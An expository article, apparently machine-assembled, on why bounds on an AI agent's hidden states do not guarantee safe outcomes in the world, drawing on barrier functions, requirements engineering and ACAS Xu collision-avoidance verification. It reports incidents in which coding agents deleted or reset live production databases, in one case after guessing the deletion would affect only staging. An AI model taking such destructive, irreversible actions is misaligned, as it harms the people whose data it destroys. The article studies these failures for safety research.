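# Internal-state bounds and world-state safety for AI agents that act through tools

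## How an agent, its tools and the world form one loop

An internal-state bound guarantees that the numbers inside a neural network stay within a stated set while the network runs. World-state safety requires that things outside the network, such as bank balances, files, servers and the positions of vehicles, never reach a condition that counts as harm. Control engineers have long sought world-state guarantees for cars and robots. More recently, researchers have proposed internal-state bounds for large language models, the neural networks that produce text one small piece at a time. The relationship between the two matters most for AI agents, which are language models that act through other software, because an agent's output can move money or delete a database.

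In their textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A language model does both through tools. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as a function interface to a computer program that runs outside the model, where the model writes the function's name and arguments. Some tools only fetch information, such as the current time, while others change something, such as the content of a website. A database query in SQL can do either.

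According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the model emits a structured request, code outside the model runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. Engineers call the software that manages this exchange the runtime.

### Once round the loop

Suppose a small company keeps customer records in a live database and has a disposable copy, the test database, where programmers try out changes. A programmer tells an agent to clear the test database. The agent has one tool that reads files and another that runs SQL on the database at a given address, and a settings file lists the address of each database.

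The world state is the condition of everything outside the network that matters for harm. In this case it includes the contents of both databases, the settings file, the backups and the permissions that come with the agent's password. It also includes facts that nobody has written down, such as a colleague having moved the live data to a new server last week. *ProgAgent* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, makes a similar distinction. It treats databases, files and the tools themselves as part of the environment, while a separate record holds the instructions and results the agent has received so far.

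An observation is the part or description of the world state that reaches the agent at a given step. When the agent opens the settings file, it sees the label TEST_DB and an address, but not the contents of the server at that address. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies control theory to language-model agents and assumes that an agent never has perfect access to the true state, only a description such as the HTML of a web page. Reports on the agent's own actions can also be unreliable, and *MAGMA-GEN* (2026) allows for tool feedback that is random or incomplete.

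The runtime adds the new observation to the history and feeds the whole history to the network. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the network computes long lists of numbers called activations, which are the hidden state. *Sparsity Is Necessary* (2026) treats a language model's hidden state as one of several possible ways to compress a history of observations. The history may have gaps, because runtimes often cut or summarise old messages once a conversation is too long for the model's input. A warning the programmer typed three hours ago can influence the hidden state only if the warning, or some summary of it, is still in that input.

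The network uses the hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token. The runtime picks one, appends it and repeats the process until the tokens form a complete action, such as a command to delete every table at the TEST_DB address or a question to the programmer. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026), a paper on the safety of agents over many turns, counts the runtime as part of the agent's policy because the model's output is only text until the runtime interprets it as an action.

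Neither database has changed yet. The change comes when the runtime passes the command to the tool. A gate would sit just before this point, to check the proposed action and allow, block or replace it before it takes effect. The tool's action then depends on the command and on what is at the address.

An incident of 28 July 2026 shows how much can depend on this step. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* records a developer's report that a coding agent running on Claude Opus 5 reset a live database while repairing a personal project. The agent had run a command that compares versions of a database's structure. Prisma, the software behind the command, needs a second, throwaway database for the comparison and resets it before use. Prisma's *About the shadow database* warns that giving the main database's address for the throwaway one might delete all the data, and the agent gave the live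 database's address. According to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, Prisma dropped all 22 tables and rebuilt the structure from an outdated folder of instructions, so two tables missing from the folder were not recreated. Both accounts rely on the developer's Reddit post. The developer had given the agent access to the live system, and later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

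The same thing can happen without an agent. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a post on the support forum of the hosting company Railway, azarapersi describes running the command with a live address and ending up with no tables. Prisma's behaviour followed from the command and the address, regardless of who or what had supplied them.

The next world state depends on the agent's action, on other people and processes, and on chance. While the agent works, a customer may sign up, a colleague may load new records or a nightly job may start. The action may also fail. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) gives the example of a command to turn off the lights, which works with 90% probability and otherwise leaves them on because of network delay or a system error. The new world state produces the agent's next observation, which affects what it does next.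 If the delete command times out, for example, the agent receives an error message, and its next action depends on that message. Engineers call this a closed loop because each step's effects shape the next step's input.

### The loop in symbols

The world state is s, the observation is o, the hidden state is h, the action is a and the outside influence is d. The subscript t counts the steps. The sign ~ means "drawn at random, with probabilities that depend on".

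- oₜ ~ O(sₜ): the world state produces an observation.
- hₜ = E(o₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ): the history of observations and actions produces a hidden state.
- aₜ ~ π(hₜ): the hidden state gives a probability for each action.
- sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ, dₜ): the action, by way of the tool, and the outside influence produce the next world state.

This follows Pandya and colleagues closely, except that they leave d inside the probabilities of T. They also use a separate symbol for the physical action, because the text "steer left" must first become a steering command, such as −1 radian per second, or advice that a human driver may or may not follow. In the four lines above, T includes that conversion.

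The network and the world change at different rates. A single tool call may take fifty tokens to write, and the network enters a new hidden state at each token. An internal-state bound has to hold in every one of these states, although the world may change only once, when the tool runs.

Nobody knows T in full for a real company's servers. An environment model is a stated account of T, together with a stated range or probability for d. For the database agent, the account might consist of three statements, any of which may be false: the delete command removes only the tables at the given address, the label TEST_DB belongs to the test server, and no other program writes to that server in the meantime.

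PocketOS, a firm that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live data in April 2026 when an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted a storage volume. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, quotes the agent's later explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, the rehearsal copy of the live system. A model's later account of itself is weak evidence of what it computed at the time. The founder more usefully described the hosting service, where one call could erase a volume without confirmation and the newer backups sat on the same volume as the live data. An environment model that predicted the deletion would affect only staging would have been wrong about this service.

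### The two claims

A safety method for an agent can aim at either of two statements.

The internal claim: hₜ is in C at every step t.

The world claim: sₜ is never in F, at any step t.

The certified set, C, contains the hidden states within which the method guarantees the network will stay. The failure set, F, contains the world states that count as harm. For the database agent, F contains every world state in which the live database lacks a customer record it should hold. In Pandya and colleagues' example of a shopping assistant, F contains every bank balance below the user's monthly cost of living. They give each world state a margin, its signed distance from that threshold, so a balance of 2,300 dollars against a cost of living of 2,000 has a margin of 300. They insist that F belongs to the space of outcomes, not the space of text.

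The members of C are lists of activations, and the members of F are states of databases and bank accounts, so the internal claim and the world claim do not mean the same thing. Deriving the world claim from the internal claim requires using O, E, π and T.

### Forward invariance and barrier functions

Both claims apply to every step, and testing cannot cover every step of every possible conversation. Control theory offers a method for proving such claims by checking a condition on a single step. A set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves. For a system that moves in discrete steps, *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to one requirement: from every point in the set, the next point is also in the set. If the state is inside at step 0, it is therefore inside at step 1, then at step 2, and so on.

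A system can be outside the failure set now without being in such a set. The tutorial's running example is a small car on a race track, in a workspace of 6 by 4 metres. Its speed ranges from 0.1 to 1.5 metres per second, and it can brake at up to 1 metre per second squared. At top speed, the car needs about 1.1 metres to slow to its minimum speed. If it is heading straight for the edge from half a metre away, it is still outside the failure set, but it can neither brake nor turn in time. At 0.5 metres per second, it needs only 12 centimetres to slow to the minimum. The set of safe positions therefore shrinks inward from the edge of the track as speed rises. A useful certificate has to account for how the system moves as well as where it is.

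A barrier function turns the check into arithmetic. It assigns each state a number b that is zero or more inside the set and negative outside, so that for hidden states C = {h : b(h) ≥ 0}. (Control papers usually write h for the barrier function itself, but h is already the hidden state.) The condition to verify is

b(hₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − α) · b(hₜ), with 0 < α ≤ 1.

At each step, b can fall by at most a fraction α of its current value. If b starts at 1 and α = 0.5, then b is at least 0.5 after one step, 0.25 after two, 0.125 after three and about 0.001 after ten. In general, b(hₜ) ≥ (1 − α)ᵗ · b(h₀). Neither factor on the right is negative, so b never becomes negative and the state never leaves C. These are lower bounds, and b can also rise. *Koopman-Based Linear MPC for Safe Control using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes the same exponential decline of the bound.

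α sets how quickly the state may approach the boundary of the set. With α = 0.1, the bound after ten steps is still about 0.35. With α = 1, the condition requires only that b stay at or above zero, so the state may go from the middle of the set to its boundary in one step. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) requires that at each state in the set, some available control input satisfies the inequality, and the guarantee holds only if the controller applies such an input at every step. Where the controller is already fixed, as in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025), the inequality has to hold for the one next state that results.

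Discrete steps make the check more demanding in one respect. A car that moves continuously cannot leave a region without crossing its boundary, so in continuous time it is enough to check that motion at the boundary never points outward. A system that moves in steps can jump past the boundary, from b = 1 to b = −2 for example, so the inequality must hold throughout the set. *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions* (2019) extended barrier functions to discrete time in this form and applied them to agents that only partly observe their surroundings.

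Checking the inequality also requires a rule of motion for the system, which determines what the next state can be. When the rule includes outside influences, d, there are two usual ways to treat them, as the tutorial by Wang and colleagues explains. One assumes that d stays within stated limits and requires the set to hold for every value within them. The other assigns d a probability distribution and gives a guarantee that holds with a certain probability. For a hidden state, the rule of motion is the network's computation together with each token or tool result that arrives.

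Guarantees of this kind appeal to people who work on language models because whoever runs a model can read and overwrite its activations. A method can therefore correct the hidden state as each token appears, without retraining or a model of the outside world. The guarantees also offer a proof about every step, whereas a filter on finished text has only a success rate on past examples. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a method, BarrierSteer, whose guarantees depend on how well the barriers it learns from data capture the intended notion of safety.

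## Why a bound on hidden states does not bound the world: the argument and two worked examples

A bound on an agent's hidden states can hold at every step of a run that ends in harm. A single example proves that the bound does not guarantee safe outcomes in the world, and a network with one hidden number can produce such a run.

### A reactor and one hidden unit

Suppose x is the number of degrees by which a reactor is above or below its target temperature. If nobody intervenes, the deviation grows by a fifth at every step. A network reads x, computes one hidden number h, and subtracts h degrees:

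- hₜ = tanh(xₜ)
- xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ − hₜ

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. It hardly changes small inputs, but it maps inputs far from zero to values close to −1 or 1. For example, tanh(4) is about 0.9993. Let the failure set contain every deviation of 10 degrees or more, and let the certified set be the interval from −1 to 1.

The hidden unit never leaves that interval, whatever the temperature. The function b(h) = 1 − h² is never negative, so it satisfies the barrier inequality with α = 1. The proof uses only the shape of tanh and needs no facts about the reactor. The temperature, however, depends on where it starts and how fast it grows:

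| Start and growth factor | Step 0 | Step 3 | Step 6 | Step 8 | Step 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 6, factor 1.2 | 6.00 | 6.73 | 7.99 | 9.30 | 10.16 |
| x = 4, factor 1.2 | 4.00 | 3.28 | 2.04 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| x = 4, factor 1.3 | 4.00 | 4.80 | 6.56 | 8.78 | 10.41 |

The network can remove at most one degree per step. At 6 degrees the deviation grows by 1.2 degrees per step, so the network falls further behind with each step, and the reactor enters the failure set at step 9. At 4 degrees it grows by only 0.8 degrees per step, and the temperature settles at its target.

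A safety claim about the reactor is still possible. With a factor of 1.2, the set of deviations up to 4.9 degrees either way is forward invariant. The next deviation, 1.2x − tanh(x), rises with the current deviation x because its slope is never below 0.2. The highest next deviation therefore comes from x = 4.9 and is about 4.88 degrees. By symmetry, the lowest is about −4.88 degrees, so both are inside the set.

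With a factor of 1.3, the same calculation gives 6.37 − 1.00 = 5.37, which is outside the set. Starting at 4 degrees now ends in failure, as the last row of the table shows. The network and its bound are the same in all three rows. The factor is a property of the reactor that someone has to measure.

A tighter bound on h than [−1, 1] would limit the temperature. Because tanh never gives the same output for two different inputs, h lies within ±0.99989 exactly when x lies within about ±4.9. Whether x stays in that range, and so whether h stays within the tighter bound, again depends on the factor.

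A method that overwrites activations could keep h in the narrower set by lowering any value above 0.99989 to that limit. The internal bound would then hold even if the reactor started at 6 degrees. The reactor would still pass 10 degrees at step 9, because the network would be removing slightly less heat than before. It would also no longer be possible to tell from h that the temperature was above 4.9 degrees.

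### Bounds that hold for every behaviour

Some networks satisfy bounds like [−1, 1] by construction. *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks* (2020) proves one for the gated recurrent unit, or GRU, a type of network that carries its hidden state from one step to the next. Each new hidden value is a weighted average of the old value and a new one that tanh keeps within [−1, 1]. An average of two numbers in that interval is also in it, so a hidden state that starts there never leaves. A state that starts outside converges to the interval exponentially. The argument works for any weights, so it applies equally to a GRU trained to cool the reactor and one trained to overheat it.

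Many large language models have layers that normalise activations, with a similar result. A common type divides a list of activations by its root mean square, the square root of the average squared value. After the division, a list of 4,096 activations has a Euclidean length of at most √4096 = 64. The layer then multiplies the activations by scaling factors fixed in training, so the result is still bounded. A certificate that the length before scaling never exceeds 64 would hold whether the model was writing a recipe or deleting a company's records.

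Bounds on hidden states help engineers study whether a network's own computation is stable. A certified set can rule out behaviour only if it is narrower than the bounds the architecture already imposes. BarrierSteer is designed to learn such a set. Even a narrow set can only separate situations that produce different hidden states.

### Two databases that look the same

Suppose the agent from the earlier example, which a programmer has told to clear the test database, uses a settings file that is sometimes wrong. In most runs the address labelled TEST_DB leads to the test database, but in a few it leads to the live production database, which holds the customer records. The two databases have the same table names and give the same replies to every query the agent sends before it deletes anything.

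The agent reads the same instruction and settings file whether the database is the test one or the production one, so its first hidden state is the same in both cases. It therefore gives each action the same probability. Any given action also gets the same reply in both cases, which leads to the same next hidden state. This repeats until the deletion, so every sequence of hidden states and actions up to that point has the same probability in both cases.

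Therefore, for any set C of hidden states, the agent's hidden state is equally likely to leave C before the deletion in both cases. No choice of C stops the agent on production while letting it proceed on test. The hidden states may well differ after the deletion, for example when an alarm message arrives, but the records are already gone by then.

Suppose the agent deletes with probability 0.9 and otherwise asks the programmer a question, and 1% of runs are on production. Harm occurs in 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9% of runs. If 20% of runs were on production, the same network under the same bound would cause harm in 18% of all runs. The share of runs on production depends on how the company maintains its settings files, and nobody could find it by examining the network.

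A bound could make the agent more cautious. If the bound cut the probability of deletion to 0.1, harm would fall to 0.1% of runs, but the agent would clear the test database in 9.9% of runs instead of 89.1%. In both cases, the agent destroys one production database for every 99 test databases it clears.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) describes the same limit in software for a zoo turnstile. The turnstile sends one signal when a visitor inserts a coin and another when a visitor pushes the barrier. Jackson and Zave point out that if the signals were identical, the software could not distinguish the two events. The remedy would be to change the turnstile's signals. For the database agent, a comparable remedy is a tool that reads from each server an identity that nobody can mislabel. The histories would then differ, and the hidden states could differ too.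 Agents do mistake their surroundings in practice. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken real systems for simulated ones.

### Four gaps

The two examples involve several different failures. Repairing one of them leaves the others in place.

**One hidden state can fit many world states.** Pandya and colleagues define a safe hidden state using a decoder, a function that turns the hidden state back into a world state. They acknowledge in a footnote that an uncertain agent's hidden state may correspond to a set of world states, all of which must then lie outside the failure set. For simplicity, the rest of their paper uses a single estimate. In the example with two databases, the agent's hidden state corresponds to two world states, and deletion is harmful in one of them.

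More training does not necessarily help. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), whether a model's internal state summarizes its history well enough depends on the question. The agent's hidden state contains everything needed to write a correct delete command for the given address, but not whether customers depend on the tables there. For some physical systems, engineers can show that the hidden state follows the world closely enough for a certificate to carry over to the world, but they have to do so for each system.

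**One certified set permits many actions.** The reactor's hidden unit can be 1 or −1 without leaving its certified set, and these values push the temperature in opposite directions. In a language model, even a single hidden state allows several actions, because the runtime draws each token at random. From the same hidden state, the database agent deletes nine times in ten and otherwise asks a question.

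An agent's later actions also depend on what its tools return. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes an agent whose tool runs a program, and which makes a dangerous request if and only if the tool returns. Some programs never finish, so examining the network's weights without the program would not show whether the agent will make the request.

**The same command can have different effects.** Suppose the agent can now identify the server correctly, and its hidden state permits only one command. A colleague may still move live data to that server between the check and the deletion. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) models the effect of a tool call as a random draw that depends on the command, and treats this randomness as a source of uncertainty separate from the agent's reasoning. It adds that the results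 often can't be undone.

*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) tests BSC-R, a mechanism that addresses the interval between decision and execution. BSC-R issues a permission that works once, for one exact action, and only if the conditions that justified it still hold when the action takes effect. In one experiment, it blocked all 4,403 actions whose context had become invalid and allowed all 5,899 whose context was still valid. It told the two groups apart using the current state of the system, which the earlier decision could not have included. But in a broader suite of 2,560 attacks, 25% ended in an invalid effect under BSC-R, compared with none under a rival mechanism called CONTINUITY. Shu therefore claims only consistency at the moment of execution, not safety in general.

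*AgentBoundary* (2026), a method for evaluating agents that use tools, addresses a similar concern. It applies the safety constraint to the change that the tool actually makes in the environment. A run counts as unsafe if the agent proposes or carries out a forbidden side effect. The agent cannot see the list of forbidden states.

**Acceptable steps can add up to harm.** In Pandya and colleagues' shopping assistant example, the balance is 2,300 dollars and the cost of living is 2,000. Three purchases of 120 dollars reduce the balance to 2,180, then 2,060, then 1,940. Each purchase is ordinary, and a rule applied to each one separately would allow all three, but the third takes the balance below the cost of living and into the failure set.

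An agent that remembers its purchases could keep a running total in its hidden state, but this does not help if two agents share the account and neither sees the other's purchases. If each spends 200 dollars, each calculates a remaining balance of 2,100 dollars, while the real balance is 1,900. Similarly, the reactor drifts from 6 degrees to above 10 in steps of at most 0.86 degrees.

### What a specification needs from the world

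Long before language models, software engineers worked on the closely related problem of how a description of a program could guarantee anything about the lifts, aircraft or bank accounts that the program controls. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave the standard answer in 1997, in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*. Zave says on her website that, in the paper's view, the environment is "the only thing" that matters for requirements.

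The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* takes its definitions from that paper. A requirement is a property that the customer wants and the machine is supposed to bring about. Domain knowledge is a property that the environment has with or without the machine. A specification is a property that engineers can implement directly in the machine, and that supports the requirement. With R for the requirement, D for the domain knowledge and S for the specification, the relationship is

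D, S ⊢ R

The sign ⊢ means that R follows from the statements on its left. Some authors write K or E instead of D. In general, R does not follow from S alone. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) explains Zave and Jackson's position that requirements engineering is complete only when someone has found a suitable pair of domain assumptions and specification.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives the example of a lift whose customer wants the car to stop at the right floor. The machine can only switch the motor and read a sensor at each floor, and cannot observe the car's position directly, so the specification is to switch the motor off when the floor's sensor comes on. Two facts about the equipment connect this rule to the requirement. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor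 stops. The car therefore stops a quarter of an inch below the floor.

Suppose the brake wears and the car now rises 12 inches after the motor stops. The machine does exactly what it did before, and the car halts 3.75 inches too high. The stopping distance plays the same role as the growth factor in the reactor.

*A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) describes a case, credited to Jackson, where the missing fact mattered more. An aeroplane was supposed to allow reverse thrust if and only if it was moving on the runway. The software allowed it when sensors detected that the wheels were turning. On a wet runway the wheels slid without turning, so the software blocked reverse thrust when the pilot tried to engage it, and the aeroplane overshot the runway. The software had met its specification, but D contained the false statement that an aeroplane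 moving on a runway has turning wheels.

The company's database fits the same pattern. R is that the production database never loses a customer record. S might be that the agent sends delete commands only to the address labelled TEST_DB. D is the environment model, which includes the statement that the label belongs to the test server. If the label is wrong, R can fail while S holds.

An internal-state bound is further from R than S is, because a specification describes behaviour at the interface, where commands go out and replies come in, while hidden states lie behind it. Jackson and Zave write that events inside the machine that the environment does not share are "of no interest in requirements or specifications" and matter only for programming. A bound on hidden states is relevant to R only if it yields a statement about which commands the agent sends in response to which observations.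 Like any other specification, that statement still needs D to establish R.

Machine learning makes both parts harder to write down, because training data determines the system's behaviour and often conceals its assumptions. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) tested an automatic braking system in a driving simulator. A trained network detects pedestrians, and a fixed rule brakes when it finds one. They kept the system the same and varied the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction, and the weather. The car sometimes failed to brake properly for small children, for people crossing from left to right, and in bad weather. Bennaceur and colleagues propose three possible repairs, which are changing the system, restating the requirement or narrowing the stated surroundings. Extreme fog, for example, may be outside the conditions in which anyone should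 claim the car is safe.

Research on verifying neural networks faces the same division. In *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018) accept that analyzing a network by itself can contribute to a safety argument if the analysis is combined with an environment model, but they add that models in a suitable form are hard to obtain. They instead put the network and a vehicle model into one set of equations and search for a barrier function for the combined system. In their case study, a network steers a simple car along a path at constant speed. The barrier is a function of the car's distance from the path and its angle to the path, which are both part of the world state. They prove that, if their equations for the car's motion hold, the car never leaves a region around the path.

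### When every permitted action is harmless

There is one case in which the internal claim does yield the world claim without any knowledge of the current world state. Suppose that, from every hidden state in C, the network can choose only actions that are harmless in every world state. In symbols, for every such action a, every world state s outside F and every possible outside influence d,

T(s, a, d) is outside F.

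If the world starts outside F and the hidden state is in C, the world is still outside F after the first action. It stays outside F after every later action as long as the hidden state stays in C. This closes all four gaps, because the result holds whichever world the agent is in, whichever permitted action it chooses, whatever effect follows and however many steps it takes.

The argument depends on its premise about actions and tools. If the administrator gives the agent a password with read-only access, no SQL the agent writes can delete a customer record. This is true of every hidden state, inside C or outside it, so the bound adds nothing. The bound contributes only if the agent has dangerous tools and C excludes every hidden state from which it might use them. Such a set would protect the production database, but it would also prevent the agent from ever clearing the test database.

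Establishing the premise takes care, because a command that looks harmless may not be, like the comparison command that reset a live database in the July incident. Harmlessness also depends on what F contains. A password that only allows reading tables prevents lost records, but it does not prevent the agent from copying customers' addresses into an email. Language models also usually give every possible token a probability above zero, so a harmful command remains possible from any hidden state unless the runtime removes it from the choices. If the probability of a harmful command is at most one in a million per action, the probability of at least one harmful command in 10,000 actions is at most 1%, which is useful but weaker than a guarantee that none will occur.

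Engineers can sometimes redesign the surroundings to make the premise true. Godfrey and colleagues discuss traffic lights that never show green in both directions, which prevent collisions only if drivers obey them. To remove that assumption, they suggest steel walls that rise from the road on red, so that a driver who ignored the light would hit a wall rather than another car. They note that the argument still relies on working hardware and power.

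In many settings, no action is harmless in every world state. Pandya and colleagues point out that an agent driving a car towards an obstacle at high speed can cause an accident by refusing to steer. It is often more realistic to require only that each action be harmless in the states where the agent may use it. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) takes this approach. It sorts the environment into a limited number of abstract states and lists the permitted actions for each. The list always includes HALT, which hands control to a person. The method assumes that halting ends the episode safely unless the environment is already in an unsafe state. The list applies to any controller, including a language model whose hidden states nobody has examined, but using it requires knowing which abstract state the environment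 is in.

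## Aircraft collision avoidance: checks on the network versus checks on the flight

Researchers have checked a set of small neural networks from ACAS Xu, first in isolation and later as part of a simulated flight. ACAS Xu is the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Verification programs proved several sensible properties of the networks' outputs, but in some simulated encounters the networks steer an aircraft into a near collision.

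The designers of ACAS X computed the best advisory for each possible encounter in advance and stored the results in lookup tables. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), the tables take up several gigabytes. Kyle Julian and colleagues proposed in 2016 to save memory on board by replacing the tables with neural networks, which need about a thousandth of the space.

Bak and Tran (2022) describe the networks in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. Once a second, the system receives the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing and relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It then advises no turn, a weak left or right turn of 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn of 3 degrees per second. There are 45 networks, one for each combination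 of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons.

### Checks on the outputs

A neural network verifier tries to prove that every input meeting one condition produces an output meeting another. A well-known property of this kind is that the network advises a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Katz, Julian and colleagues write in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) that researchers proved this property in 2017 with a program called Reluplex. The proof covers infinitely many combinations of distance, angle and speed, which testing could not do.

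ACAS Xu has remained a standard test for such programs. It was one of the benchmarks in the 2026 round of a yearly competition, in which thirteen tools took part (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer.

A property of this kind covers a single run of the network, but an encounter lasts a minute or more and the network gives new advice every second. Whether a turn is enough to avoid a collision also depends on how the aircraft moves. When turning at 1.5 degrees per second, an aircraft flying at 100 feet per second has a turn radius of about 3,800 feet, while one flying at 1,200 feet per second has a radius of nearly 46,000 feet. The property doesn't include the turn radius or the intruder's path after the advisory.

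Engineers can also compare a network with the table it replaces. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes a hybrid system that divides the inputs into boxes and uses a verifier to check, for each box, whether the advisories the network could give agree with the table's. A network that agrees everywhere is as safe as the table, whose safety depends on how well its designers modelled real encounters.

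An output property concerns the advisory, which is the last thing the network computes before the aircraft moves, while a bound on hidden activations concerns an earlier step. To use such a bound to rule out collisions, an engineer would first have to show which advisories it excludes. The engineer would then still need a model of the flight, as with an output property.

### Working backwards from a near collision

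Bak and Tran set out to prove that the whole system, including the networks, the aircraft and the intruder, is safe. Their failure set contains every near mid-air collision, meaning every state in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation.

Their environment model is deliberately favourable. The intruder flies straight at constant speed. The controlled aircraft also keeps a constant speed and turns at exactly the advised rate as soon as the advisory arrives. The sensors make no errors. With v for an aircraft's speed, θ for its heading and u for its turn rate, the equations of motion are

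- x′ = v cos θ
- y′ = v sin θ
- θ′ = u

where x and y give its position and the prime means rate of change. For the controlled aircraft, u is −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. For the intruder it is zero. Bak and Tran accept that a real system must cope with turning intruders, slow pilots and noisy sensors, but they argue that it should at least be safe without them.

The system gives no turn advice beyond 60,760 feet, or about 11.5 miles, so every encounter starts outside that range. The method searches for a path from there to a near collision:

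1. **Round the state.** Sort positions into squares 500 feet wide, speeds into bands of 100 feet per second and headings into bands of 1.5 degrees. The network receives one representative input for each combination. The number of inputs is now finite, so running the network on each one reveals all of its advice.
2. **Divide up the near collisions.** Only relative positions matter, so place the intruder at the origin, flying east. Four squares cover the positions within 500 feet. With 11 speed bands for the controlled aircraft, 12 for the intruder, 240 headings, 5 previous advisories and 2 cases for vertical motion, this gives 1,267,200 pieces.
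3. **Go back one second.** Run the equations of motion backwards from a piece, using the turn rate of its previous advisory. The result is the exact set of states that could have led to it.
4. **Discard impossible histories.** Run the network on each rounded state in that set, and keep only those for which it really gives the advisory in question. Which network was in use depends on the advisory before that, so try all five.
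5. **Repeat.** Keep going back until no earlier states remain or a path reaches a distance of more than 60,760 feet. If no path from any piece gets that far, the system with rounding is safe.
6. **Replay any counterexample.** Take a starting point from a path that does get that far, and fly it with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft still come too close, the counterexample is genuine. Otherwise, halve one of the rounding widths and search again.

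Bak and Tran prove that continued refinement ends in either a proof for the rounded system or a genuine counterexample. The method only has to run the networks, so their internal structure does not matter. The computation it needs depends on the number of rounded states, which multiplies with each additional state variable.

Most other methods work forwards and analyse the network. Verisig, an earlier tool, converts a network with S-shaped activation functions into an equivalent hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with discrete jumps. An existing program for hybrid systems can then calculate where the vehicle may go. Forward methods usually overestimate the set of reachable states. Safety proofs remain valid with an overestimate, but the set may include near collisions that could never happen.

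### Four encounters

On a server with 128 virtual processors, Bak and Tran usually found a counterexample in less than a minute. They describe four near collisions that also occur with the original networks:

| Controlled aircraft (feet per second) | Intruder (feet per second) | Duration (seconds) | Network's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | 58 | A turn as soon as the intruder came within range |
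| 114 | 1,100 | 61 | A turn back into the intruder's path |
| 964 | 1,198 | 75 | A right turn that continued through the last seconds |
| 111 | 390 | 159 | A switch from weak left to strong right near the end |

In the first encounter, the controlled aircraft flies at about 95 miles per hour and the intruder at about 760. The network advises a turn at the first opportunity, as a sensible output property would require, but the aircraft still end up 309 feet apart. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might help because the system could start the turn earlier.

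The second encounter is worse because the system causes the near collision. The intruder approaches from behind, and based on the starting positions and speeds that Bak and Tran list, the two aircraft would have passed more than 4,200 feet apart if both had flown straight. The network advises a long right turn, which brings them within 254 feet. Engineers often evaluate collision avoidance by counting near collisions with and without the system over many simulations. A system can reduce the total and still cause some near collisions.

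In the last encounter, the advice switches just as the intruder passes directly behind. The intruder's bearing, one of the network's inputs, is an angle between −180 and 180 degrees, so at that moment it jumps from one end of the range to the other although the aircraft have barely moved. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the near collision.

Random simulation would have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters at equal altitude and found an average of 17 near collisions per batch. In those near collisions, the controlled aircraft never flew faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882 feet per second. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, the average fell to 0.07 per batch, or about one near collision in 21 million encounters.

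The backward search also proved that the rounded system is safe under a narrower range of conditions, when the controlled aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof used squares of 250 feet and speed bands of 50 feet per second, and checking its 3.7 million cases took 32 minutes. It does not cover the original networks, which receive unrounded inputs. An operator could make it apply by building the rounding into the aircraft's software, and Bak and Tran suggest that this might suit certification. The proof fails between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and the third encounter in the table is a genuine counterexample from that range.

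The proof holds only if the environment model covers everything the aircraft will meet. If an intruder turns, or a remote pilot takes three seconds to respond, the proof no longer applies, although the networks and their outputs are unchanged. Each counterexample already assumes a straight-flying intruder and perfect sensors, so allowing other intruders and sensor errors would add dangerous encounters without ruling it out. But a counterexample does depend on the aircraft moving roughly as the equations describe. The third encounter ends with the aircraft 498.5 feet apart, only 1.5 feet inside the limit, so a slightly different turn rate might have kept them outside it.

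### Ranges and probabilities

A model can also allow for turning intruders and imperfect pilots, by giving either a range or a set of probabilities for their behaviour.

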